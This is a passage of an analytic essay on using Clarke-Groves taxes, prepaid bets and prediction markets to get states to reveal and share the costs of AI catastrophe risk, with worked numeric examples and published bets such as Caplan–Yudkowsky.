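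The tax also discourages exaggeration. In the larger programme, which cost 90 and charged each state 30, A could get approval by claiming a risk of 13%. Under the pivotal tax, A would then pay 35, the combined loss of B and C. The programme is worth only 20 to A after its share, so A would lose 15 by exaggerating.

### The tax money and the losing state

The tax of 15 has to leave the group. Suppose the organiser handed it back in equal parts of 5. B could then report 1% instead of 4%, which would lower its reported net value to −15. The total would be exactly zero, so the programme would still go ahead, A's tax would double to 30 and B's refund would rise to 10. B would again profit from understating its fear. Tideman and Tullock therefore say that the money "must be wasted or given to nonvoters", though they suggest that pairs of communities could swap their surpluses. Two groups of states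 could do the same only if neither cared what happened in the other, which is hard to arrange when the risk is a global catastrophe.

In the example, the tax uses up the programme's entire net gain of 15, so the three states together end up no better off than if they had done nothing.

Clarke and his followers expected the waste to be tiny because they had large electorates in mind. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if American citizens voted this way on the whole federal budget, the taxes would total about $2,000. Clarke calculated that with more than ten participants, and assigned prices about 10% away from what each would pay for the last unit, the surplus would be at most 0.05% of the cost. An agreement among a few AI powers would have fewer participants and less accurate prices, and in the example the tax is a quarter of the cost.

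Better guesses at each state's benefit can reduce the tax. If the organiser had assigned shares of 35, 15 and 10, the net values would be 15, 5 and −5. No state would be pivotal, so there would be no tax revenue to waste. Tideman and Tullock would appoint an official to set the shares and cut the official's pay as the total tax rises. But the official must not use a participant's past reports, because a state that expected its answer this year to raise its share next year would distort that answer. An organiser dealing with governments would have to rely on measures such as national income or the size of each state's AI industry, which are poor evidence of what a government believes.

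Even with the better shares C loses 5, and the organiser cannot base compensation on C's reported loss, because C would then report a larger one. Tideman and Tullock accept this and compare it to majority voting, where the minority also bears its losses. They would rely on constitutional limits to prevent the worst abuses, such as a vote to turn one person's house into a park. Sovereign states can refuse to join, which creates another problem.

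The organiser could also choose h so that nobody loses. It would assign no shares and charge each state only the part of the 60 that the others' benefits don't cover. A then pays 60 − 25 = 35 and B pays 60 − 55 = 5. C pays nothing, because the benefits of A and B already exceed 60. Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy and every state gains, but the payments total only 40 of the 60 needed.

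| Rule, with honest reports | Payments by A, B, C | Net gains of A, B, C | Money left over or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindahl split | 40, 16, 4 | 10, 4, 1 | none |
| Pivotal tax, equal shares | 35, 20, 20 | 15, 0, −15 | 15 left over |
| Pivotal tax, no assigned shares | 35, 5, 0 | 15, 15, 5 | 20 missing |

### Why no version balances the budget

Since Groves's formula leaves h open, a designer might hope to find a version in which the payments always sum to zero. The designer need not consider other kinds of rules, because Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that any rule that always makes the efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy has to be a Groves rule (restated in Green and Laffont 1979, *Coalition Incentive Compatibility*). Their proof let participants hold any values at all. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to much narrower sets of possible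 values, which matters here because a state's net value can vary only as far as its estimate of the risk does.

No choice of h balances the budget for every set of honest reports, as an example with two states shows. Suppose the programme's net value to each state is either +10 or −15, so it should go ahead only if both values are +10. In that case each state receives the other's 10, and the two extra amounts set by h must total −20 to balance the budget. In the other three cases the programme does not go ahead, and the extra amounts must total zero. But each state's extra amount depends only on the other's report, so if the totals are zero in those three cases, the total must also be zero when both values are +10.

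A's extra amount can depend only on B's report. Call it a₊ when B reports +10 and a₋ when B reports −15. Call B's extra amounts b₊ and b₋ in the same way, depending on A's report. A balanced budget requires four things:

a₊ + b₊ = −20

a₋ + b₋ = 0

a₊ + b₋ = 0

a₋ + b₊ = 0

Adding the first two lines makes the four amounts sum to −20, but adding the last two makes them sum to zero, so no choice of h can work. Groves and Ledyard cite a more general theorem by Leonid Hurwicz with the same conclusion. Balance can still happen by chance, as it does with the shares of 35, 15 and 10, but *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free Rider Problem* describes such cases as rare.

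### Collusion

The proof of honesty covers only a state acting alone, and two states acting together can escape the tax. A pays 15 because the net values of B and C total −15 without it. If B reports a risk of 7% instead of 4%, its reported net value is 15, which cancels C's −15. The programme would then go ahead without A, so A is no longer pivotal and pays nothing. B pays nothing for overstating, and A can share the saving with it. In case C reports a lower net value than they expect, A and B could both overstate. If each reports 15%, each has a reported net value of 55, which is enough on its own to outweigh C.

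That version only saves A money, since the programme was worth having anyway, but collusion can also push through a programme that isn't. The net values of the 90 billion programme are 20, −10 and −25, so the group should reject it. If A and B both report 12%, each appears to have a net value of 30. Either value alone outweighs C's −25, so the programme goes ahead and nobody is pivotal or pays a tax. A can then privately pay B 15, which leaves A and B each 5 better off and C 25 worse off. B has to trust A, because if A reported honestly, B would be pivotal and pay a tax of 5. Allied governments with a long record of dealings could probably trust each other that much.

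Green and Laffont proved that no choice of h can prevent even part of this manipulation. Tideman and Tullock found that the gain to each colluder grows with the square of both the number of its partners and the error in the assigned shares. They still thought the method less vulnerable to collusion than most voting, partly because coalitions are harder to organise when people decide many questions at once. That is little reassurance when there are only a handful of states and one main question.

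### Weaker honesty with a balanced budget

Some economists have kept the budget balanced by settling for something weaker than a dominant strategy. In Groves and Ledyard's scheme, each participant requests an amount of the public good, and the government buys the total. Each pays an assigned share of the cost, plus a penalty for requesting more or less than the average of the others, minus a rebate that grows with the spread among the others' requests. The rebate doesn't depend on a participant's own request, so it doesn't affect how much that participant requests. With three or more participants, total penalties always equal total rebates.

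For the three states, with equal shares and a suitable scale, the payment could be

q/3 + (1/60) × [⅔ × (m − a)² − ½ × d²]

where m is a state's own request, a is the average of the other two requests, and d is the gap between those two. With the version of the programme that can grow or shrink, the states settle where A requests 30, B 18 and C 12. Spending is 60, the efficient amount, and the payments are 22.2, 17.4 and 20.4, which sum to 60 exactly. The organiser can also work out from each request what the last dollar was worth to that state. C, whose benefit is 5, is still 15.4 worse off.

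The weakness is that C's request of 12 is its best choice only while A requests 30 and B requests 18, so the result is only a Nash equilibrium. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, call this a considerably weaker basis than dominant strategies. They also note that Hurwicz refined the scheme so that its equilibria are Lindahl equilibria, which here would bring back payments of 40, 16 and 4. In either version, governments would have to know one another's requests or reach them through repeated rounds, and a government that expected further rounds could mislead the others in the early ones. Groves and Ledyard did not suggest using their scheme directly, and thought the next step was to design how participants would reach the equilibrium.

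Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget in another way in the 1970s. Under their scheme, a state's payment depends on the benefit its report would bring the others, averaged over what they might believe. The other states supply the money, so the budget balances. Suppose everyone agrees that each of the two states is equally likely to have a net value of +10 or −15. A state that reports +10 makes the programme possible, and half the time the other state gains 10 from it, so the other state pays it the average, 5. A state that reports −15 receives nothing.

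Honesty is now best on average if the other state is honest. A state with a true value of −15 that claims +10 collects 5 but bears a loss of 15 half the time, so it expects to lose 2.5 by lying. This holds only if both states accept the same odds and each knows that the other does. If the reluctant state privately thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the other wants the programme, it collects 5 for certain by lying and expects to lose only 1.5, so it lies. To use this scheme for AI, governments would need common knowledge of how likely each of them is to hold each estimate of the risk, but the scheme is meant to find out those estimates. A state with a value of −15 would also expect to pay 2.5, so it would do better by staying out.

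### What a report of willingness to pay contains

Suppose the pivotal tax works and A honestly reports that the programme is worth 50 to it. That figure is the product of three judgements: the probability of catastrophe, the size of the loss, and the share of the risk that the programme would remove. A government would report 50 if it put the probability at 10% and the loss at 1,000, and expected the programme to halve the risk. It would also report 50 if it put the probability at 5% and the loss at 2,000, or if it put the probability at 20% but expected the programme to remove only a quarter of the risk.

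The organiser needs only the product to decide on this programme, but the product is not enough for an agreement that asks more of the states that see more danger, or for governments that want to learn from one another's estimates. Asking about several programmes would help to separate a government's faith in each one from the other factors, because the ratio of two reports would show how much more risk it expects one programme to remove than the other. But probability and loss would stay mixed, because both multiply the value of every programme that acts on the same catastrophe. The organiser would have to agree a figure for the loss with each state or use another method to estimate the probability.

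A state's report also reflects motives unrelated to safety, such as a trailing state's interest in a cap that holds back the leader. Under the pivotal tax, even an honest trailing state would report a higher figure because of that interest.

The proof also assumes that a state values each dollar the same however much it pays. Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, points out that the tax ignores what a participant can afford, so it could bankrupt one. And if paying the tax lowers people's demand for the good by making them poorer, they can't state that demand until they know the tax. A large economy could ignore both problems for a tax of $15 billion, but they would matter more if the burden included giving up years of AI development.

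### When one state's evidence would change another's estimate

Groves's proof assumes that a state's own report cannot change the others' total, S, and that the others' information cannot change the state's true value, v. These assumptions fit matters of taste, such as how much a town wants a park, but they don't fit a government that would revise its estimate if it saw another government's test results.

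Suppose A and B are deciding on a programme that costs 40. As before, each percentage point of risk makes the programme worth 5 more to each of them. A's secret tests add 3 points to the risk and B's add 2, so anyone who saw all the evidence would put the risk at 5%, which makes the programme worth 25 to each state. A would pay 30 of the cost and B would pay 10, so their net values are −5 and 15. These sum to 10, so the programme should go ahead.

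Under the Groves rule the organiser pays A an amount equal to B's net value. But B's net value now depends on A's evidence, so the organiser has to use A's report to calculate it. If A honestly reports 3 points, it receives 15. If it claims 5 points, B's net value appears to be 25, and A receives that instead. A profits by exaggerating even though B is honest.

A different payment fixes this. Given B's 2 points, the programme is just worth doing if A's evidence also adds 2 points, bringing the risk to 4%. At that threshold B's net value is 10, so the organiser pays A 10 whenever the programme goes ahead, however far A's report is above the threshold. A then prefers the programme exactly when A's evidence adds at least 2 points, so honesty is its best choice as long as B is honest. By the same reasoning, B pays the organiser 10. Each state therefore bears 20 of the cost, and because their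 shares and stakes are equal, the two governments want the same decision.

Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, though. Suppose B's tests found nothing but B reports 2 points anyway. The true risk is 3% and the programme is worth 15 to A, which pays 30 and receives 10. If A reports honestly, it ends up 5 worse off. It would do better to stop the programme by reporting less than 2 points. A's best report now depends on whether it trusts B. The same problem arises in auctions where one bidder's information would change another's valuation. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, note that generalised versions of Vickrey's auction still encourage honesty and sell to the bidder who values the item most, but bidders generally have no dominant strategy.

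Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that when anyone's private information has two or more separate parts, an efficient decision is in general incompatible even with honesty in equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than honesty as a dominant strategy. When each participant's information is a single number, as in the example, a rule can reach the efficient decision with everyone honest in equilibrium, provided that information which makes a participant favour an option more also raises that option's total value to the group. In the 1999 version of their paper, they credit Steven Williams and Roy Radner with the earlier proof, from 1988, that dominant strategies fail.

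A state's private information about AI has several parts. Suppose A and B now pay 20 each, and A also knows how much the programme would cost its own laboratories. In one case A's evidence adds 4 points and its laboratories would lose 10. In the other its evidence adds 2 points and its laboratories would lose nothing. The extra 2 points in the first case make the programme worth 10 more to A, but the laboratories' loss cancels this. A therefore values the programme equally in both cases, whatever B's evidence is, and no payment could give it a reason to behave differently in one case than in the other.

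The right decision differs between the two cases. Suppose B's evidence adds 1.5 points. In the first case the risk is 5.5%, the two states' benefits total 55, and the costs, including A's laboratories, total 50, so the programme should go ahead. In the second case the risk is 3.5%, the benefits total 35 and the cost is 40, so it should not. A knows which case is true but neither gains nor loses by reporting it.

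Jehiel and Moldovanu found that the efficient result cannot be achieved even when one participant's information affects another's value only slightly. Their theorem does not measure the loss, which may be small when the effect is small. It also assumes that each participant's information is statistically independent of the others', but governments that test the same AI systems would tend to find the same things. Earlier work on auctions used correlated information to get honest reports, but Jehiel and Moldovanu note that those schemes may need payments with no upper limit. States could also avoid the theorem's result by settling part of the payments after they see how the programme turned out, as in Claudio Mezzetti's two-stage scheme.

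How much this weakens the pivotal tax depends on why governments disagree. If C has seen all of A's evidence and still believes 1%, its estimate works like a preference, and honesty remains its dominant strategy. If C believes 1% only because it has not seen A's tests, its honest report of the programme's value rests on incomplete evidence, and the organiser may reject a programme that C would have supported after seeing them.

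## The case for public bets

An honest report under the pivotal tax gives the value of a programme, which depends on both the probability of catastrophe and the size of the loss. A bet can isolate the probability, because the odds a party accepts reflect mainly how likely it thinks the event is. An ordinary bet on catastrophe fails, as scoring rules do, because nobody can collect the winnings afterwards. But the sceptic can pay first, and the other party can repay the money with more on top if no catastrophe has happened by a set date. Several people have made such prepaid bets about AI.

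### Why bettors trust bets

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that people who make public claims should bet on them. He wrote on the economics site Econlib (2021) that bets help by "clarifying contentions and raising the price of error". A bet on unemployment, for example, has to name a figure and a date, so the bettor can't explain afterwards that he meant something else by "high unemployment". Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a tax on bullshit, a phrase that a post on Econlib (2013) repeats with approval.

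Caplan treats a single bet as weak evidence. In Econlib's *What a Bet Shows* he compares it to one tennis match, which a weaker player can win by luck, and compares a betting record to a tennis ranking. He had won 14 out of 14 bets at the time. One reader of the 2021 post objected that Caplan mostly finds people willing to bet against the status quo at even odds. Such bets bring small, steady gains, and one loss can wipe them all out.

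That objection is serious for bets on catastrophe. If the true risk were 2% a year, someone who bet against catastrophe every year for ten years would still have an 82% chance of winning every time. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance would be 99%. Ten straight wins are therefore only weak evidence that the risk is 0.1% rather than 2%.

Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason, lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment and concluded that betting on ideas is a mistake. He thinks it locks people into positions, makes them root for an outcome and turns the result into a contest for status. In his reply on Econlib (2016), Caplan asked what difference it makes whom people root for "unless either party has the power to change the outcome for the worse". Governments have that power, since a state that stood to win money from an AI incident could relax precautions at its own laboratories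 or classify a borderline event as an incident.

Tabarrok's proposal for forecasters might help here. As quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, he proposes that a newspaper bet part of a forecaster's salary at the odds his own forecast implies, choose its side of the bet at random, and tell him which side only after the event. The forecaster then has no reason to want either outcome.

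A modest public bet gives a large state little incentive to be accurate. Suppose the bet is one contract that pays $1 if the event happens, bought or sold at the forecast price r. Averaged over buying and selling, the forecaster's expected gain is zero whatever he forecasts. His average squared gain or loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where p is his true belief, so his gains and losses vary least when he forecasts honestly. That gives him a reason to be honest only if he dislikes risk, and a large state would hardly notice the variation on a modest stake.

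### Prepaid bets on the end of the world

In January 2017 Caplan bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid him $100 at once. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky pays Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans failed to align with their goals ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then, or if someone deliberately destroys the world with an AI under their control. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heirs if they inherit more than $200 of value from him.

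In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities, made a larger bet with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Grilo paid €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation. The bet covers extinction from any cause. Grilo thought the yearly risk of human extinction was about one in ten million. Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028.

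Colbourn then accepted Caplan's 2017 terms with larger sums. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), posted on 21 April, Caplan reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030.

All three bets double the sceptic's money in a surviving world, but they take different lengths of time to do it. If T is the term in years, the yearly return above inflation is 2^(1/T) − 1. A party that counts interest at rate i breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is

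1 − (1 + i)^T / 2

| Bet | Paid first | Repaid if the world survives | Real return a year | Break-even, no interest | Break-even, 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% | 50% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, spring 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 at the end of 2027 | 21% | 50% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 21% | 50% | 40% |

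Colbourn's acceptance in 2024 fits his stated beliefs, since a 50% chance of owing €20,000 roughly offsets €10,000 received up front. Yudkowsky's acceptance is much weaker evidence of his beliefs. He wrote under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on a Go match between a computer and a champion and on the American election, while Caplan kept winning his bets. He wanted Caplan's run of luck to be on the side of human survival, and the terms required Caplan to mention this.

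Another commenter described an older bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world is not destroyed. Yudkowsky owes nothing if nobody builds such a system, so the bet leaves out most of the disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. Ignoring interest, the bet is a good deal for Yudkowsky as long as he thinks the chance of building such an AI and surviving it is below 1%.

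### A menu of prepaid bets

A single offer shows only whether someone's estimate is above or below one threshold. A range of offers could show the estimate itself. The menu that follows is invented, like states A, B and C, and does not come from the literature. A state names a risk r, and a fund pays it

K × (r − r²/2)

at once, where K sets the scale. If no catastrophe comes by the deadline, the state repays K × r. If one comes, it repays nothing.

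Ignoring interest, a state that believes p expects to gain

K × (r − r²/2) − (1 − p) × K × r = K × p²/2 − K × (r − p)²/2

Only the last term depends on r, and it is zero when r = p, so the state does best by naming its true belief. It never expects to lose by joining, because a state that sees no risk can name zero and pay nothing.

The menu works like a stack of small loans. When a state raises r slightly, it receives 1 − r dollars now for each extra dollar of repayment. It wants more of these loans until r reaches its own estimate. Caplan's offer of one dollar now for two later is the loan at r = 50%.

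With K at $100 billion, honest states would do this:

| State | Risk it believes and names | Receives now | Repays if no catastrophe comes | Expected gain by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $9.5 billion | $10 billion | $500 million |
| B | 4% | $3.92 billion | $4 billion | $80 million |
| C | 1% | $0.995 billion | $1 billion | $5 million |

A sceptical state could supply the money. If C paid A's advance, it would expect to gain $400 million. A payer expects a gain only if the named risk is more than twice its own estimate, so C would also expect to gain from paying B, but A would not.

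This fixes the main defect of scoring rules, because the worried state gets its money while it can still use it. A could spend its $9.5 billion on safety work, as PauseAI could spend Grilo's euros. The incentive to be honest is modest, though. If A named 7% instead of 10%, it would lose $45 million on average, half of what it would lose for the same lie under the quadratic scoring rule.

### The loan objection

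The economist Scott Sumner read the 2017 terms and asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since borrowers wouldn't repay those if the world ended either. Caplan had already partly agreed, describing his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because above that rate he could double his $100 without betting.

Interest matters even more for the menu, because the probabilities are small. Suppose the fund adds interest to the repayments at a rate that turns out 5% too low over the whole term, or about 1% a year for five years. A state then does best by naming 1 − (1 − p)/1.05, which is 14.3% for A, 8.6% for B and 5.7% for C, even though C believes the probability is 1%. If the rate is 5% too high, A does best by naming 5.5% and the other two by naming zero. The organiser would have to know each government's real cost of money more precisely than anyone knows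 the risk from AI.

Access to ordinary credit makes the problem worse. A receives 9.5 and owes 10, so the menu costs it about 5.3% on top of the interest. If bond investors will lend A the same 9.5 for the interest alone, bonds are cheaper for A whatever risk it expects, because bondholders can't collect after a catastrophe either. A would then name zero. If bonds instead cost 2% more than the fund's interest over the term, each state that already borrows would take the menu's loans until they cost as much as its bonds, which happens at about r = 2%. A, B and C would all name 2%, so the menu would measure their borrowing costs rather than their beliefs about the risk.

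Robin Hanson, an economist who has worked on betting markets since the 1980s, raised this objection to an early version of Yudkowsky's idea. That version was a market where people who expected a later apocalypse would pay people who expected an early one. Hanson argued that such trades would only reveal interest rates. Yudkowsky conceded the point, and participants in a later discussion, *Betting on bad futures*, still treated it as close to decisive.

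The 2024 bet shows the size of the gap. Colbourn said he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income but could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10% a year. At that rate, he would owe about €14,200 on a €10,000 loan at the end of 2027, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. Critics told him to take the loan. He replied that such loans had their own risks and that he expected his investments to grow by more than the bet would cost him.

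Caplan uses the same reasoning against the worriers. He says that people who seriously expected AI to end the world would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy the time left, and that he has never met anyone who does. The argument has some force against a person who thinks extinction by 2030 is more likely than not, but little against state A, which puts the risk at 10% and so would have a 90% chance of having to repay the debt.

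### Collateral and trust

The sceptic also needs to get the money back. In a post on Econlib (2012), the economist Garett Jones proposed "uninsurance", a policy in which the believer, as seller, receives the premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. He suggested that a believer might have to promise $2 in twelve years for each dollar today with collateral, and perhaps $4 without it. These are returns of about 6% and 12% a year, and the higher return would compensate for a roughly even chance of default. Jones thought the believer's trustworthiness was the real barrier.

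Full collateral assures the sceptic of repayment but removes the believer's reason to bet. Suppose A receives K × (r − r²/2) at the start and has to lock up its whole repayment, K × r, until the deadline. If the catastrophe comes, the locked money is useless to A, and if it doesn't, the money goes to the fund. Either way A has lost K × r²/2, which is $500 million if it reports 10%. Every report above zero loses money, whatever the state believes, so all three states would report zero.

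Participants in *Betting on bad futures* found a partial way round this. A believer can pledge a house and go on living in it, so the collateral still has some use before the world ends. A government could pledge a port or a stake in a national company while continuing to run it. Colbourn considered pledging his house to other bettors, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract, and states have even less recourse against one another.

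If there is no collateral, a borrower that may not repay looks like one that is frightened. Suppose a state expects to escape repayment with probability d for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change of government. Its best report becomes

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If C believes the risk is 1% and sees a 10% chance that a later government will repudiate the debt, it names 10.9%, slightly more than an honest A with a perfect credit record would name. One reader of the 2017 bet thought the most important question in valuing it was whether both parties would remember to settle in 2030.

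### Betting to be seen

Since a loan would usually be cheaper, people who accept these bets probably have another motive. Colbourn said that his main one was to signal how serious he was, and that he would rather bet against people who dismiss the danger than against people who share his worry. He also offered to bet as much as $250,000, because he thought a small stake would not impress anyone. Some of his critics answered that observers learn less about a bettor's beliefs when he bets for publicity, because he is then willing to accept bad odds.

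The same applies to governments, which have more to gain than a private campaigner from influencing an audience. A state that wanted others to pay for safety might accept poor odds on catastrophe as a cheap form of advocacy. A state that wanted investors to trust its AI industry might offer generous odds to anyone betting on catastrophe. Readers of the 2017 bet noted that the stakes were trivial compared with the bettors' incomes. A stake of a few hundred million dollars would be just as trivial to a large state with billions at stake in its share of the burden.

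### Bets on policy and on nearer events

Some people worried about AI have proposed betting on protective policies instead of on doom. One of them might bet, for example, that the United States will impose a moratorium on new data centres before 2030. She thinks she is more likely to be alive to use the money if the moratorium happens than if it doesn't, so she should accept odds that other people wouldn't.

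Suppose she thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that humanity would survive with probability 90% if it passed and 50% if it failed. A dollar she keeps is useful only if she survives, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. A contract that pays a dollar if the moratorium passes is useful to her with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She should therefore pay up to 0.09/0.54, or about 17 cents, for the contract, even though she gives the moratorium only a 10% chance. The odds implied by that price are 1.8 times the odds she gives the moratorium, which is the ratio of 90% to 50%. So the premium she will pay shows how much safer she thinks the policy would make the world.

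To measure the premium, an observer has to know the worrier's honest forecast of the moratorium, and a market price would combine the forecast with the premium. Money may also be worth less to a worrier after a good policy has passed, if she would have spent it on campaigning for one. Critics add that a $100 bet on a moratorium acts as a $100 bounty for anyone who can block it, and that it ties up money that could have gone to the campaign. The idea is weaker still for governments because they make the policies, so no rival would bet with Washington on whether it will pass a law.

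Bets on economic events avoid that difficulty. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager agreed in August among five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 that, in some quarter before the end of 2033, American real output per person would be at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. The terms name the official data series, exclude a rebound from a recession, count only humans in the population and provide for an arbiter if the statistics become ambiguous. No money is held in escrow, and each bettor relies on the others' reputations.

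The odds of 4 to 1 imply a 20% probability if a dollar is worth the same either way. If explosive growth made everyone so rich that a dollar was worth half as much, the same odds would imply 33%. Bets on indicators can therefore be distorted in the same way as bets on catastrophe, though less severely.

Poorly chosen indicators can also stop tracking what a bet is about. Two people bet $5,000 against $25,000 on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Both labs' revenues then grew so far beyond those thresholds that even a collapse in investment would probably not have counted as a crash.

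Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that is worded differently. Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that the world economy has plausibly reached one of several extremes by the end of 2044. States would be unlikely to let an opponent judge the outcome, but they could write a treaty that attaches duties to observable events, without betting.

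In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen tells people worried about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options with strike prices far below current prices, while keeping the rest of their portfolios invested. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so these would pay off if the market collapsed. He thinks most disasters would include a panic before the end, when the owner could cash in. He takes the worriers' failure to buy puts as a sign that deep down they don't expect things to be so bad.

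The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Puts lose money in the first case and may pay too late to matter in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that people worried about safety have mostly given him bullish advice, such as to buy Nvidia shares. They agree with the optimists that AI will be transformative and disagree with people who think it is a bubble. Cowen's reply about a stage of panic depends on how a catastrophe unfolds. Puts would make money during a series of worsening accidents, but not in a sudden loss of control. An investor who refuses to buy them may think the risk is low, but could just as easily expect any catastrophe to be sudden.

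### Prediction markets

A prediction market replaces the single opponent with many anonymous ones. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a group forecast. A government could be asked to use this price instead of reporting its own estimate, so it would have nothing to misreport.

Prices for distant events are poor forecasts, however, because traders have to lock up money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives. Even a trader who was certain of survival would pay only about 3 cents for it today if he could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Someone who read that price as a probability would infer a 97% chance of extinction. A similar contract ending in January 2030 would sell for about 85 cents and seem to imply a 15% risk. A market that paid interest on deposits could fix this, but traders who bet on extinction could still never collect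 their winnings.

Hanson's answer was to trade something that stays valuable until just before a catastrophe. In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* he imagines a refuge in a mine with food and power for years. It would house forty expert foragers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and would open every six months to change residents. Organisers would auction tickets for the amateurs' places years ahead, along with tickets to a matching holiday resort. Some tickets would be valid only if a stated event had happened, such as a break in relations between the United States and Russia. The prices of these refuge and resort tickets would both rise with the chance of the event, but the refuge price would also rise with the chance that a disaster followed, so comparing the two would show how dangerous traders thought the event was.

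Hanson accepted that outsiders would have to subsidise the scheme. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that the scheme covers only disasters in which shelters help, the ticket holder has time to reach one and the staff still honour the ticket. A mine might protect people from a pandemic but offer little protection from an AI system looking for survivors. The essay proposes betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. A trader could then collect her profit before the catastrophe, but her bet would be only as good as the later opinions it tracked.

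Thin trading also makes prices cheap to move. Hanson designed an automated dealer for thin markets that always quotes a price and in effect pays each trader the logarithmic score of the price she leaves, minus the score of the price she found. Suppose states used such a market on an AI incident to set their burdens, and the sponsor had the dealer multiply the scores by $10 million. If A believed 10% and pushed the price down to 7%, it would lose about $62,000 on average. Under the proportional split, the same understatement saved A $5 billion. In a busy market, A might have to spend much more than $62,000, because other traders could profit by pushing the price back up. Keeping the price down would be far easier in a market with a few dozen small traders.

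Politics stopped the best-known government attempt, the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson had helped to design for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would have let people trade on events in the Middle East. *Best Guess* (Klarreich, 2003) gives Syria's future output and Iran's political instability as examples. According to The Washington Times (2003), the organisers planned to register 1,000 traders at first, open trading on 1 October and admit at least 10,000 by January. They also invited website visitors to suggest further topics, which Klarreich calls a public relations blunder.

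Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference on 28 July 2003, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day (Meirowitz and Tucker, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, 2004). In *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), Wyden's office also objected to a budget request of $8 million over two years. Hillary Clinton, then a senator, called the project "a futures market in death", as KSL reported, and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, thought it gave people a reason to commit terrorism. Dorgan argued in a letter to a newspaper, *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), that it invited manipulation by people who wanted to win their bets.

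Hanson later studied the press coverage and, according to Econlib (2005), found that better-informed reports were more favorable to the market. The Pentagon gave in before informed opinion had time to form. Daschle's objection would be harder to dismiss for AI than for Syrian output, because a laboratory employee with a few thousand dollars at stake could cause or conceal a small incident. Legislators would probably attack a treaty market on AI deaths in the same terms.

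In 2026, people worried about AI have few markets in which to bet on its risks. The person who proposed bets on policy found a market on whether any place in the United States would adopt a data-centre moratorium, but none on a national moratorium. Metaculus has an extinction question and questions on several of Caplan's bets, including one on explosive growth from AI, but its users make forecasts rather than trades. Most of the money directly at stake on the large questions comes from private wagers like Colbourn's and Moll's, in which two people negotiated the odds without a market to test them.

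### What an offer to bet tells a rival

Caplan once explained the shortage of bets by saying that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth". Another explanation, from economic theory, doesn't require anyone to be evasive. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational traders who start from the same assumptions will not bet with each other purely because they have since learned different things, a result known as the no-trade theorem.

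In the proof, A and C agree to a bet, and each knows that the other has agreed, knows that the other knows, and so on. Across all the situations in which both would accept, A must expect at least to break even on average, and so must C. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two averages add up to zero. Since neither can be negative, both must be zero, and neither side expects to profit. The proof requires A and C to share the same starting assumptions. Otherwise they would calculate the averages with different weights and could both expect to win.

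Suppose governments A and C agree that a serious AI incident has a 10% chance of happening within two years. A then runs a secret test, which gives an alarming result 80% of the time if an incident is coming and 10% of the time if not. A offers C a bet in which C pays $4 billion if an incident occurs and A pays $1 billion if none does. At 10%, C would expect to gain $500 million. But A probably wouldn't make this offer unless its test had been alarming, and an alarming result raises the probability to 0.08/0.17, or 47%. At 47%, C would expect to lose about $1.35 billion. C should refuse the bet and become much more worried about an incident. One of Caplan's readers lost several small bets to his brother as a boy, and concluded that his brother was probably right whenever he was willing to bet.

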